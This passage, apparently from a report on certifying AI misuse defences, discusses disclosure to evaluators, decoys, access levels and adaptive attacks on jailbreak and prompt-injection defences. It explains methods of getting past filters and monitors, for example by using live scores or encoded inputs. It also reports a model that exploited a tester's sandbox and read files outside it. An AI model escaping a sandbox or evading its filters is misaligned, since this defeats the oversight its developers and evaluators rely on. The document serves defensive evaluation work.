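| Laboratory lacked the design | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Laboratory had the design | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Anderson's equality is between the case where both sides have the design and the case where neither does, and both entries are 1,000 hours. Briefing the laboratory in confidence makes the system ten times harder to attack than in either of those cases. If the design later leaks, the system falls back to 1,000 hours, the same as under full openness, whereas a system whose laboratory never saw the design falls to 100 hours.

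The result holds only if there are many flaws and they vary widely in how hard they are to find. Hiding the design must also slow both sides by the same factor, both must search in similar places, and the developer must fix whatever the testers find without adding new flaws. Anderson meant the model partly as a baseline, to make it easier to spot cases where an asymmetry favours one side. The chat service has at least one such asymmetry, because retraining may introduce new blind spots. The formula also describes only the average rate of finding flaws, and a single fatal flaw may compromise a system however rare the others are.

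### MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card launched in 1994, is a useful test of these arguments. Transport operators used it for tickets, including London's Oyster card, and many offices used it to open doors. Its maker, the Philips business that later became NXP Semiconductors, kept the card's encryption algorithm secret.

In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered much of the algorithm from the chip itself. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, which they published with two co-authors the following year, describes how they polished the chip away layer by layer, photographed each layer through a microscope, and used software to recognise the repeated patterns of its logic gates. They then worked out what the circuit did from the gates and their connections.

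A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands reached the same result by a different method, studying the messages that cards and readers exchanged. Their 2008 paper, *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, described weaknesses that let them recover a secret key in less than a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two attempts to authenticate to a genuine reader. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop publication, and the court refused.

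Asking the four questions would have shown from the start that this design was a poor secret. Nobody was likely to guess it, but anyone could buy cards and take them apart. Attackers could repeat the attack as often as they liked, which is the condition Aitel had in mind. NXP could not change the algorithm in cards that people already carried, and every attacker could learn about it from one published paper.

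The keys did better on the list, since operators could give different cards different keys. But they were only 48 bits long, so a machine that tried a billion keys a second would find one in about 39 hours on average, even if the algorithm had no other weakness.

Hiding the algorithm appeared to work for about 13 years, but it also kept outside cryptographers from pointing out the weaknesses while the maker could still have fixed them cheaply. Anderson's symmetry failed in the attackers' favour because the defenders could no longer repair the design by the time it became public. A strong algorithm with a long key would have stayed secure even after the same microscope examination revealed its design.

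One case can't show how often hidden designs hold up, partly because researchers write papers about the ones they break. But it does suggest that the laboratory could ask any developer who relies on a hidden design what would still protect the system if someone published the design tomorrow, and how long it would take to replace the defences that no longer worked.

### Defences that work by deception

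Some defences work by misleading the attacker. A company may fill its network with decoys, which are fake machines that look worth attacking, or run honeypots, which are fake services that record what intruders do. The experiments show that these defences depend on secrecy in a less simple way than one might expect from the idea that a trap everyone knows about should catch nobody.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, a large controlled experiment. Professional penetration testers (139 by the paper's count, 138 in the team's slides) each had a day to explore a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but on which every exploit failed. Independently of this, the researchers told roughly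 half of the testers that "there may be deception on the network", without mentioning decoys.

The analysis covered 123 people and included their use of EternalBlue, a well-known exploit that worked on several of the real machines. The last column of the table below shows the number of success messages on participants' screens divided by the number of people with usable recordings.

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported (mean) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (mean) | EternalBlue success messages per person |
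|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 6.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 3.4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 3.2 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 3.7 |

People who faced decoys reported fewer successful exploits and sent less traffic to real machines than people who didn't. Those who faced decoys without being warned produced almost three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group, probably because they blamed their tools and kept retrying.

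The warning didn't help participants avoid the decoys. Warned participants targeted twice as many decoys as unwarned ones (3.4 against 1.7 on average) and set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

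Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work even better when attackers know that deception is in use. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decoys work. The warned group had the fewest EternalBlue alerts but slightly more success messages than the unwarned group, and the differences in success messages were not statistically significant. Only 11 warned people tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned people, which the researchers read as slower progress, although it could also reflect caution. The researchers made many comparisons and left out most of those that were not significant. On a network without decoys, the warning had no significant effect. Over half of the participants said their usual engagements last a week or more, so a single day may have been too short for them to use the warning.

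AI agents now do some of this work, and researchers have tested them in a similar way. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes RedHerring, a system that hides decoys in a program's source code. Each decoy looks like a real vulnerability, so an agent searching for flaws wastes effort trying to confirm it. The researchers put five decoys into each of 70 versions of open-source programs and gave agents three hours per version.

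Five AI models confirmed between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities when the code contained decoys and the models had no warning. The largest drop was for Qwen3.8-Flash, the only model that the researchers also tested with a warning. When told that the code might contain decoys, it confirmed 37.2% fewer. The two-sentence warning therefore removed over a third of the measured effect, which suggests that RedHerring partly depends on the decoys being secret, although Zhang and colleagues take the result as showing that it doesn't.

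The two percentages also have different baselines. The warned agent found fewer vulnerabilities even in code without decoys, presumably because it dismissed some real ones as fakes. The 37.2% compares warned agents only with other warned agents, so it excludes the defender's gain from the suspicion itself. With only one run per configuration, the exact figures could change in a repeat.

RedHerring combines deception with a secret similar to a key. Each decoy's dangerous code sits behind a condition that no input can meet. In one version, the program asks for a number x with x² ≡ A (mod N), where the defender has chosen A so that no such x exists. The defender knows the two prime factors of N and can quickly check that there is no solution. For anyone else, the best known method is to factor N, which is 2,048 bits long.

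But the worked example in the paper builds x by repeating a 32-bit number, so only about 4.3 billion values of x can reach the condition. A computer that checked a million values a second would rule them all out in about 72 minutes. The agents' instructions forbade brute-force input generators, and the notice explained what a decoy was but not how the defender built it. An attacker who knew the construction might therefore do much better than the warned agent did.

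Another experiment from the same month shows how much the content of the warning can matter. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, ran AI attackers against networks containing honeypots and told some of them which signs researchers use to recognise those honeypots. Uninformed agents identified 19% of the honeypots, while informed agents identified 97% and mistook the real service for a fake only 0.7% of the time. Both groups came across the signs about equally often, but the uninformed agents usually did not interpret them as deception.

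These were widely used open-source honeypots with published weaknesses, so a custom decoy might stay effective longer. They would also do badly on the list of four questions, because anyone can read the research and many operators are slow to replace what it exposes. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had not been updated for 31 months.

An evaluator who reports only that the testers "knew about the decoys" leaves out the most important detail, which is whether they knew only that decoys might exist or also how to recognise them. Being told that deception may exist slowed people down in one experiment and left an AI agent well short of its usual results in another. In a third, being told how to recognise the deception nearly defeated it, at least for spotting honeypots.

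### Testing with and without the knowledge

Extra knowledge cannot lower S, the best possible attacker's success rate, because that attacker would ignore any information that made its attacks less successful. Real testers can't always ignore such information, so their measured success rate, E, can fall when they learn more.

When a defence relies on deception, an informed team may do worse than an outsider. A laboratory that tests only with informed people could therefore pass a system that a less suspicious stranger would have broken. If it tests only with uninformed people, it may credit the system with a trick that stops working once someone describes it online. The laboratory should test deceptive defences both ways and report both results.

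Suppose the chat service sometimes answers a request for malicious code with a program that looks right but doesn't run. The laboratory measures how often testers get working code within the agreed budget, with and without this trick, and finds the following.

| What the testers know | Trick off | Trick on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the trick | 20% | 4% | 80% |
| That some programs may be fake | 18% | 7% | 61% |
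| How to recognise a fake | 20% | 15% | 25% |

Each row needs its own result with the trick off, because a warning can change how people work even when there is no trick to find. The reductions show how much the trick contributes, but a certificate is about the success rates with the trick on. An evaluator can use the 4% rate for a claim about outsiders only as long as they haven't heard of the trick, and has to allow for at least 15% if the claim must hold after a leak.

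If the uninformed testers had succeeded most often, the laboratory would have to use their success rate for informed attackers too, because the highest rate in the "trick on" column is a lower bound on S for the best-informed attackers, whichever group achieved it.

Each group needs different people, because nobody can forget a briefing. The laboratory should assign them at random so that one group doesn't end up with the better attackers. This is easier with AI agents, because the laboratory can start the same model afresh for every run and change only the briefing.

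## Deciding what to tell the evaluator

Once the chat developer has listed the facts it hopes to keep from attackers, it has to decide which of them to share with the laboratory. It can hand over design documents, code, a list of known weaknesses, live scores from the filter, and versions of the service with defences removed. It also decides how much time the laboratory gets. These choices affect which flaws the laboratory can find and which claims the result can support.

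### Design evidence in the Common Criteria

For product certification, the Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The chosen level fixes the minimum evidence the developer must give the evaluator, so the developer doesn't negotiate each item separately.

| Level | Main design evidence added | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the interfaces | None named; the evaluator looks for publicly known weaknesses |
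| EAL2 | Basic design and security architecture | Basic |
| EAL3 | Architectural design | Basic |
| EAL4 | Modular design, complete interface description, and the implementation (such as source code) of all security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Complete mapping of the implementation, and a formal model of selected security policies | High |
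| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design | High |

The evaluator gets the implementation only from EAL4 upwards. The evaluator gets more evidence at EAL3 than at EAL2, and at EAL7 than at EAL6, but the system is still claimed to resist only an attacker of the same strength. The extra documents give readers more reason to believe that the evaluator came close to finding the best attack.

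Higher levels also cost more. An EAL1 evaluation costs little, while EAL4 is probably the highest level a developer can afford for an existing product line. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a few narrow security functions. A sponsor may add requirements to a level but cannot omit any and still claim that level, so a developer who refuses to show any code cannot claim EAL4.

### Whether the defenders know about the test

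Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their networks. The US standards agency NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) calls such a test overt if the organisation's IT staff know about it and have consented. It calls the test covert if upper management has given permission but the IT staff don't know.

The guide defines overt and covert tests by what the defenders know about the test, although it introduces the distinction as a matter of what the testers know about their target. A laboratory can therefore run either kind of test, whether it has been fully briefed on the system or knows nothing about it.

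Overt tests are cheaper and more common, and they suit a broad search for weaknesses. Covert tests measure how staff respond to an attack and how much damage an intruder could do. They normally exploit only the most rudimentary weaknesses, and they take longer because the testers must move slowly to avoid notice. But they give a better picture of everyday security because staff are not on special alert.

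Suppose the chat developer's staff review flagged accounts by hand before banning them, and the written claim assumes that bans take effect within a minute. If the staff know which 20 accounts belong to the laboratory, they may ban those accounts unusually fast, or leave them alone so that testing can continue. A covert test avoids both problems. Someone the developer trusts would have to know about the test, so that staff can check whether an attack is real before calling the police.

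Scarfone and colleagues also advise that if the same people will test a network from both outside and inside, they should usually start outside. Testing inside first would give them knowledge that an adversary lacks, which "would reduce the validity of the test". The chat laboratory can do the same by attacking through ordinary accounts for a few days before opening any documents. The comparison between the two stages is rough, because the testers will also have had practice by the second, but it takes little extra effort.

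### Documents, code and known weaknesses

Design documents help most with flaws that follow from a decision somebody wrote down. The output monitor's limit of two thousand words, for example, might be stated in one line. A tester who hadn't read that line would have to think of asking for very long replies. Existing documents take little work to share, and sharing them lets the laboratory test a claim about attackers who know the design, such as former employees.

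But documents describe the system its designers intended. Suppose the documented rule is that five flagged messages bring a ban, but the code resets the count every midnight. Someone who sends four such messages a day will never be banned. The laboratory could find this quickly by reading the code, but testing alone would reveal it only if somebody thought to continue on a second day.

Code takes time to read. The reviewers of Sequoia's voting machines assumed a rate of 100 lines an hour, at which 20,000 lines would take 200 hours. The code also explains very little about the filter, which learned its behaviour from examples. The code shows what the service does with a score, but the filter's blind spots lie in the numbers that training produced.

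The nearest equivalent to the filter's source code is a copy of the filter that the laboratory can run itself. With a copy, the laboratory could try a million messages overnight without losing an account. Anyone who stole the copy could do the same, so it is one of the riskiest things to share. The developer's claim covers only attackers without a copy, so a successful attack that required one would not refute the claim.

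A list of known weaknesses saves the laboratory from rediscovering them. It also lets the testers check whether a fix removed the underlying problem or only blocked the reported example. Charnock and colleagues include known vulnerabilities in their lowest tier of disclosure, which makes sense for a list that only names categories. Working examples are far more sensitive, because anyone who steals them has a finished attack.

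The developer can't withhold this list and still make an honest claim. If it knows a phrasing that gets malicious code for ten of the 50 agreed tasks, and the attacker described in the claim could find that phrasing, the claim is false before the laboratory starts work. The developer has to fix the weakness or state the exception in the claim.

### Live scores from the filter

Live scores show the laboratory how close each message came to passing, which can greatly shorten the search for a way past the filter.

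Suppose a request scores 0.95 against the threshold of 0.8, and the tester can swap any of ten words in it for an alternative. Four of the swaps lower the score by 0.04 each, and the other six raise it by 0.04 each. Of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible versions, only the one with just the four swaps that lower the score gets through, with a score of 0.79.

A tester who sees scores sends the original, then ten versions with one swap each, then one version that combines the four swaps that helped, for a total of 12 messages. Without scores, every failed version gets the same answer, so the tester has to try versions one by one and needs about 512 messages on average. The service bans an account at its fifth blocked message, so this would use up about 100 accounts. The attacker in the developer's claim has 20 accounts, which allows 100 blocked messages and about a 10% chance of success.

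Real filters don't add up words this neatly, and outsiders may guess better than chance. But the example shows why a team's failure to break the filter with live scores is strong evidence that outsiders would fail too, and why a break that relied on those scores is only weak evidence that outsiders could succeed. Providing scores takes little staff time. The main risk is that someone who obtained a long enough record of messages and scores could train an imitation of the filter on it.

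### Versions with defences removed

If the laboratory can switch off the filter, the monitor and the bans, and use a version of the model without refusal training, it can measure what the model can do without its defences. Charnock and colleagues note that the protections on a released model can hide the limits of its abilities from evaluators.

Suppose the unprotected model produces working malicious code for only one of the 50 tasks. As long as the laboratory's tests brought out the model's full ability, the service would meet its requirement whatever attackers learned about the defences. This is the only claim the developer could make that doesn't depend on secrecy. If the model solves 40 tasks, the claim that the service meets its requirement depends entirely on the defences.

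Switching off one defence at a time shows what each contributes, but multiplying their separate failure rates doesn't reliably give the combined rate. Suppose 10% of a set of attacks get past the filter, and 10% of the same set get past the monitor when the filter is off. The share getting past both would be 1% if the defences failed independently, but it could be as high as 10% if the same disguises work against both, or zero if each defence stops the attacks the other misses. A claim about the whole service therefore needs a test with all the defences switched on.

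Unprotected versions are dangerous to hand out. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. Capable models can also cause problems during testing even when the evaluator means no harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in an external tester's sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

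### Time

Time limits the value of everything else the evaluator is given. If the chat laboratory assigns three people for five working days, they have 120 hours, less than the 200 they need to read the code. In 20 working days they have 480 hours, which leaves 280 for attacks.

Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with one to three weeks to find mostly obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to build new tests or rerun ones that failed. They add that a short deadline makes extra documents less useful. Richer access can partly make up for limited time, as the live-scores example suggests, but testers usually need more time to use new kinds of access well.

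Longer evaluations take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. They also raise the risk that the developer changes the product while the laboratory is still testing it. If the chat service's filter changes every week, a four-week evaluation could cover four filters unless the developer freezes one version.

### Three levels of access for AI models

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs miss too much, and that developers could grant deeper access while limiting leaks. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, turned this argument into a scheme that developers and evaluators can refer to when they negotiate. The scheme has three levels, which combine separate scales for access to the model, information about it, and time.

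| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the filters' responses; probabilities for each piece of text | Full view of internal states; direct access to the filters |
| Information about defences | List of defences; the filters' architecture and measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; staff access rules |
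| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues call the information at AL1 minimal, yet it includes the architecture of the filters, which they class as substantial disclosure elsewhere in the paper. So an AL1 evaluator already knows a good deal about the defences. Evaluators learn the threshold only at AL3. The chat developer's claim assumes an attacker who knows the threshold, so its laboratory needs it too, even if AL1 would be enough otherwise. The paper allows information from different levels to be combined in this way, and its levels are meant for testing dangerous abilities in general rather than for certifying defences.

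The levels also serve as a reading of European rules. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the working-group chairs for its chapter on safety and security. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but leaves open what that means in practice. It names three standards that could count as appropriate:

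- "best practice", meaning what developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks, which the paper matches with AL1
- "the state of the art", meaning the forefront of research and technology, which it matches with AL2
- "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art, which it matches with AL3

The Code is firmer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks and test methods it covers. Yet the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week for each model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given anyone more than 20 business days.

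Other parts of their reading involve more inference. The Code requires evaluators to assess how well a model's defences work, including under attack, and the paper concludes that they need substantial information about those defences. That seems right, since few outsiders could judge a defence in depth without it. The Code also requires access to the least protected versions of a model for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues extend this to testing before release, arguing that the costs and security risks are probably similar. This argument is weaker because a leak of an unreleased model may do a developer more commercial harm.

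They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that even "state of the art" methods may not be enough to comply with it. AL1 and AL2 also largely describe what developers already do. If the industry became less open, "best practice" could come to mean less access, although evaluators would still need the same access to test the same claim. A laboratory should therefore work out from the claim what access it needs, and use the levels mainly as a shared vocabulary.

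### What Anthropic gave government testers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed account by a developer of a briefed evaluation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

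Anthropic gave them most of the items the chat developer is considering:

- early versions of the defences, before they went live
- versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- details of how the defences were built, internal reports on them, and the company's list of known vulnerabilities
- detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging replies
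- live scores from the classifiers

The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The unprotected versions also helped them judge precisely how harmful a reply was. During critical phases, the testers were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

They found weaknesses both before and after the models went live. Anthropic lists five kinds of finding, with what it did about them.

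| What the testers found | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions could mislead early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, evaded detection | Restructured the defences to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Encoded requests could escape the classifiers | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Further universal jailbreaks worked by disguising inputs and outputs in ways tailored to these defences | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
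| An automated system could turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the defences |

The jailbreak that led to a redesign is the best argument for this kind of testing. A developer that learns of a structural flaw in its defences can block many attacks at once, and would learn much less from a report of one successful message.

Anthropic concludes that deeper access made the testers more effective, and the testers seem to agree. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the non-public tools and details of defences that Anthropic and OpenAI provided.

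Neither account includes a comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these weaknesses the same people would have found without the extra access. The testers were specialists who worked with Anthropic over a long period, and some of what they attacked was an early prototype. Either fact could explain much of their success. Anthropic also doesn't say which item led to which finding, or how many weaknesses there were in total.

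Anthropic's public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, come closest to providing a comparison between testers with different access. Anthropic says the bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams can find subtler attacks that need deep technical knowledge. But the two groups differ in skill as well as access. Withholding the live scores from half of the government testers for a week would have been a better experiment and required few resources.

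### The case for telling less

A developer can have good reasons to share less than Anthropic did. The most obvious is that every extra person who knows a secret may leak it. In the chat example, the phrasing that 40 employees know has about a 30% chance of staying secret for three years. If five people at the laboratory also learn it, each with the same 1% yearly risk of leaking it, the chance falls to 26%. The laboratory adds little risk because the secret was already likely to leak.

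If only two employees know a secret, it has a 94% chance of lasting three years. Telling the same five people as well cuts that chance to 81%, roughly tripling the risk of a leak. So developers have most reason to hold back the secrets they already guard most closely.

Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could also deliberately misuse the access, or that worrying findings could become public and damage the developer's reputation. The worry about reputation deserves less sympathy than the others, because a certificate is worth little if the developer can keep bad results secret.

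Sharing information with the evaluator can also expose trade secrets. The probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text can reveal its size and parts of its architecture, and detailed information about training data could help rivals copy the model. The chat developer can withhold much of this without weakening the evaluation. Training data would help the laboratory guess what the model has learned to do, but the laboratory can measure that directly with an unprotected version.

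Working with an evaluator also takes staff time. Somebody has to set up the accounts, prepare documents, answer questions and supervise visitors, and in a small company that may be the same person who has to fix the filter. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single liaison and using standard terms, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

They think developers can probably manage these problems with measures that are routine in other industries. Evaluators can study documents in a room on the developer's premises, or use temporary accounts that record every file they open. They can test a model through an interface without receiving a copy of it. These measures don't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn, and the two sides still have to agree on what happens to the records after the test.

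Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This is their weakest argument, because these voluntary assessments suggest only that companies find the current, limited access worthwhile. Companies might still be right to refuse more.

The developer's written claim largely determines what to tell the laboratory, which needs to know at least as much as the attacker described in the claim. The chat developer therefore has to share the filter's rules and threshold but can keep its administrators' passwords to itself. Anything in between, such as live scores or a copy of the filter, mainly makes up for the laboratory's shortage of time, so the developer can weigh sharing it against allowing a longer evaluation.

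### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

Outside testers of Anthropic's models still receive versions with different defences. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 2026, states that external evaluators tested versions of the model trained against harmful replies, versions without that training, or both. In June, Anthropic reported that both outsiders and its own staff had attacked the previous generation's cybersecurity defences.

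Readers of these cards need to check which version a result refers to. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter defences. The Anthropic card says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in another that it has none. This difference matters for any claim about what the model could do without defences.

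The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar US organisations did get access, and the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the decision to withhold access raised fears in the UK that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

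Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at first. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This restriction doesn't fully explain the decision, because Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations and the institute could still test it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

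A fuller explanation emerged later in the month. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) summarises in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

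The UK institute had spent more than a year learning how Anthropic's defences worked, but that knowledge was of little use for a pre-release test of a model it could not access. None of the reported reasons for the lack of access concerned trade secrets, staff time or the institute's handling of what it knew. Under the Common Criteria, a developer who withholds the product or the required evidence gets no certificate, but testing by the institute is voluntary, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without it.

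The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government has since dropped its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

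## Testing with attacks designed against the known defence

The easiest way for the chat laboratory to test the service is to send it attacks that worked on other systems. Suppose the laboratory downloads 500 known jailbreaks and the filter blocks 498 of them. This is a static test, because the laboratory chose a fixed set of attacks without regard to the defence. The developer could have trained the filter on the same collection. Even if it didn't, real attackers change a blocked message and try again, and a static test doesn't include those further attempts.

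In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent built on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no defence beyond the model's own training. A standard attack template never succeeded, so the agent would have scored perfectly on a static test. But an automated attacker that revised its attempts after each failure succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then modifies the defence, an adaptive attack has to take the new version into account. A set of messages that is an adaptive test of this week's chat filter can therefore be only a static test of next week's version.

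### Defences that fell in 2018 and 2020

Researchers learned this from image classifiers. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph can often mislabel an altered copy that a person can't tell from the original. Attackers usually find the alteration by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, and adjusting the pixels accordingly, step by step.

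Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The developers of each had claimed that it resisted attackers who knew how it worked. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers, but did not remove the weak spots it would have led them to. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks around each of these defences and broke six completely and one partially, within each original paper's threat model.

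One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image. The strongest attack its developers tested cut the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to zero with a stronger attack than the developers had tested.

The two defences that held up both trained the classifier on altered images. Under attack, these classifiers still got more than half of the images wrong, but their developers had not claimed much better accuracy than that.

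By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 recent defences from leading conferences, although the developers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only well-known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

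These counts don't tell us what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers chose the 13 to cover a variety of ideas. They didn't, however, choose them according to the results. "Broke" means accuracy fell well below the published figure, though not always to zero, and every developer who replied accepted that the attacks worked. A reader who sees "adaptive" in a test report should therefore ask what the testers tried against that particular defence.

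### An adaptive evaluation step by step

Tramèr and colleagues published each attack along with the reasoning that led to it, so that others could learn the method. The chat laboratory could adapt the method as follows.

The team studies the defence by reading the design documents, the code and the developer's own test results, looking for reasons those tests might have missed something.

For each defence, the team writes down what must be true for the defence to work and the easiest way to check whether it is true.

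| Defence | It works only if | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Reworded requests still score above the threshold | Compare the scores of plain and reworded versions of the agreed tasks |
| Output monitor | It reads the part of the reply that contains the forbidden material | Put a harmless marker phrase at different points in long replies and see where the monitor stops reacting |
| Account bans | One person can't cheaply open more accounts | Try to open more accounts than the claim allows |
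| Filter and monitor together | They miss different requests | Count how many of the requests that pass the filter also pass the monitor |

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack and adding complexity only when it fails, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed. They also found that complicated defences often depend on only one or two components, so it helps to attack those first.

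The team needs a measure of progress that rises only when the attack improves. If it looks only at the filter's score, for example, it may produce messages so harmless that they pass easily but yield no malicious code. Nasr and colleagues had this problem with one automated attacker, which learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, though this showed nothing about the strength of the defence. They checked their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

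After each failed attack, the team works out whether the defence held or the attack was poor, and changes the attack or the hypothesis accordingly. One warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list is that attackers without inside access do better than attackers with it. Inside access can't make the best possible attack worse, so such a result suggests that the informed team is using its access badly.

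**A laboratory should decide in advance when it will stop.** Otherwise it might stop as soon as it gets the result it expected. The chat laboratory has 280 hours left for attacks after reading the code. It could agree to stop when those hours run out, or earlier if it refutes the claim by getting working malicious code for two of the 50 tasks within the knowledge and budget the claim specifies.

When the team stops making progress, it should switch to another method and keep going until the hours run out, because a different attack may still succeed. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 queries per scenario, but it usually levelled off after 100 to 200. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios, while human attackers between them succeeded in all 29.

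The laboratory should also report the combined success rate of its attacks. If three attacks each work on a different five of the 50 tasks, an attacker who has all three can complete 15 tasks, or 30%, although each attack alone works on only 10%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack for each test case, rather than reporting only the attack with the best average.

If the developer repairs the service during the evaluation, the team has to test the repaired version with new attacks designed for it. Otherwise, the final result would show only that the repair stops the attacks the developer has already seen. The laboratory could set aside 80 of its 280 hours for this retesting.

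### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, according to Nasr and colleagues, researchers who built defences for language models had largely stopped designing attacks specifically to test them. Instead, they reused old lists of attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of these defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which text a model reads while working, such as an email, tricks it into acting against its user.

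| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | About 95% or more against each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | About 90% or more against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% against one; the other did about as well as no defence |

For most of the 12 defences, the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.

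The size of this jump depends on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 69% against Prompt Sandwiching and 47% against Spotlighting. Spotlighting may therefore have helped somewhat, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. They ran the search only once per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs, so the 28-point difference between Spotlighting and no defence could partly be luck.

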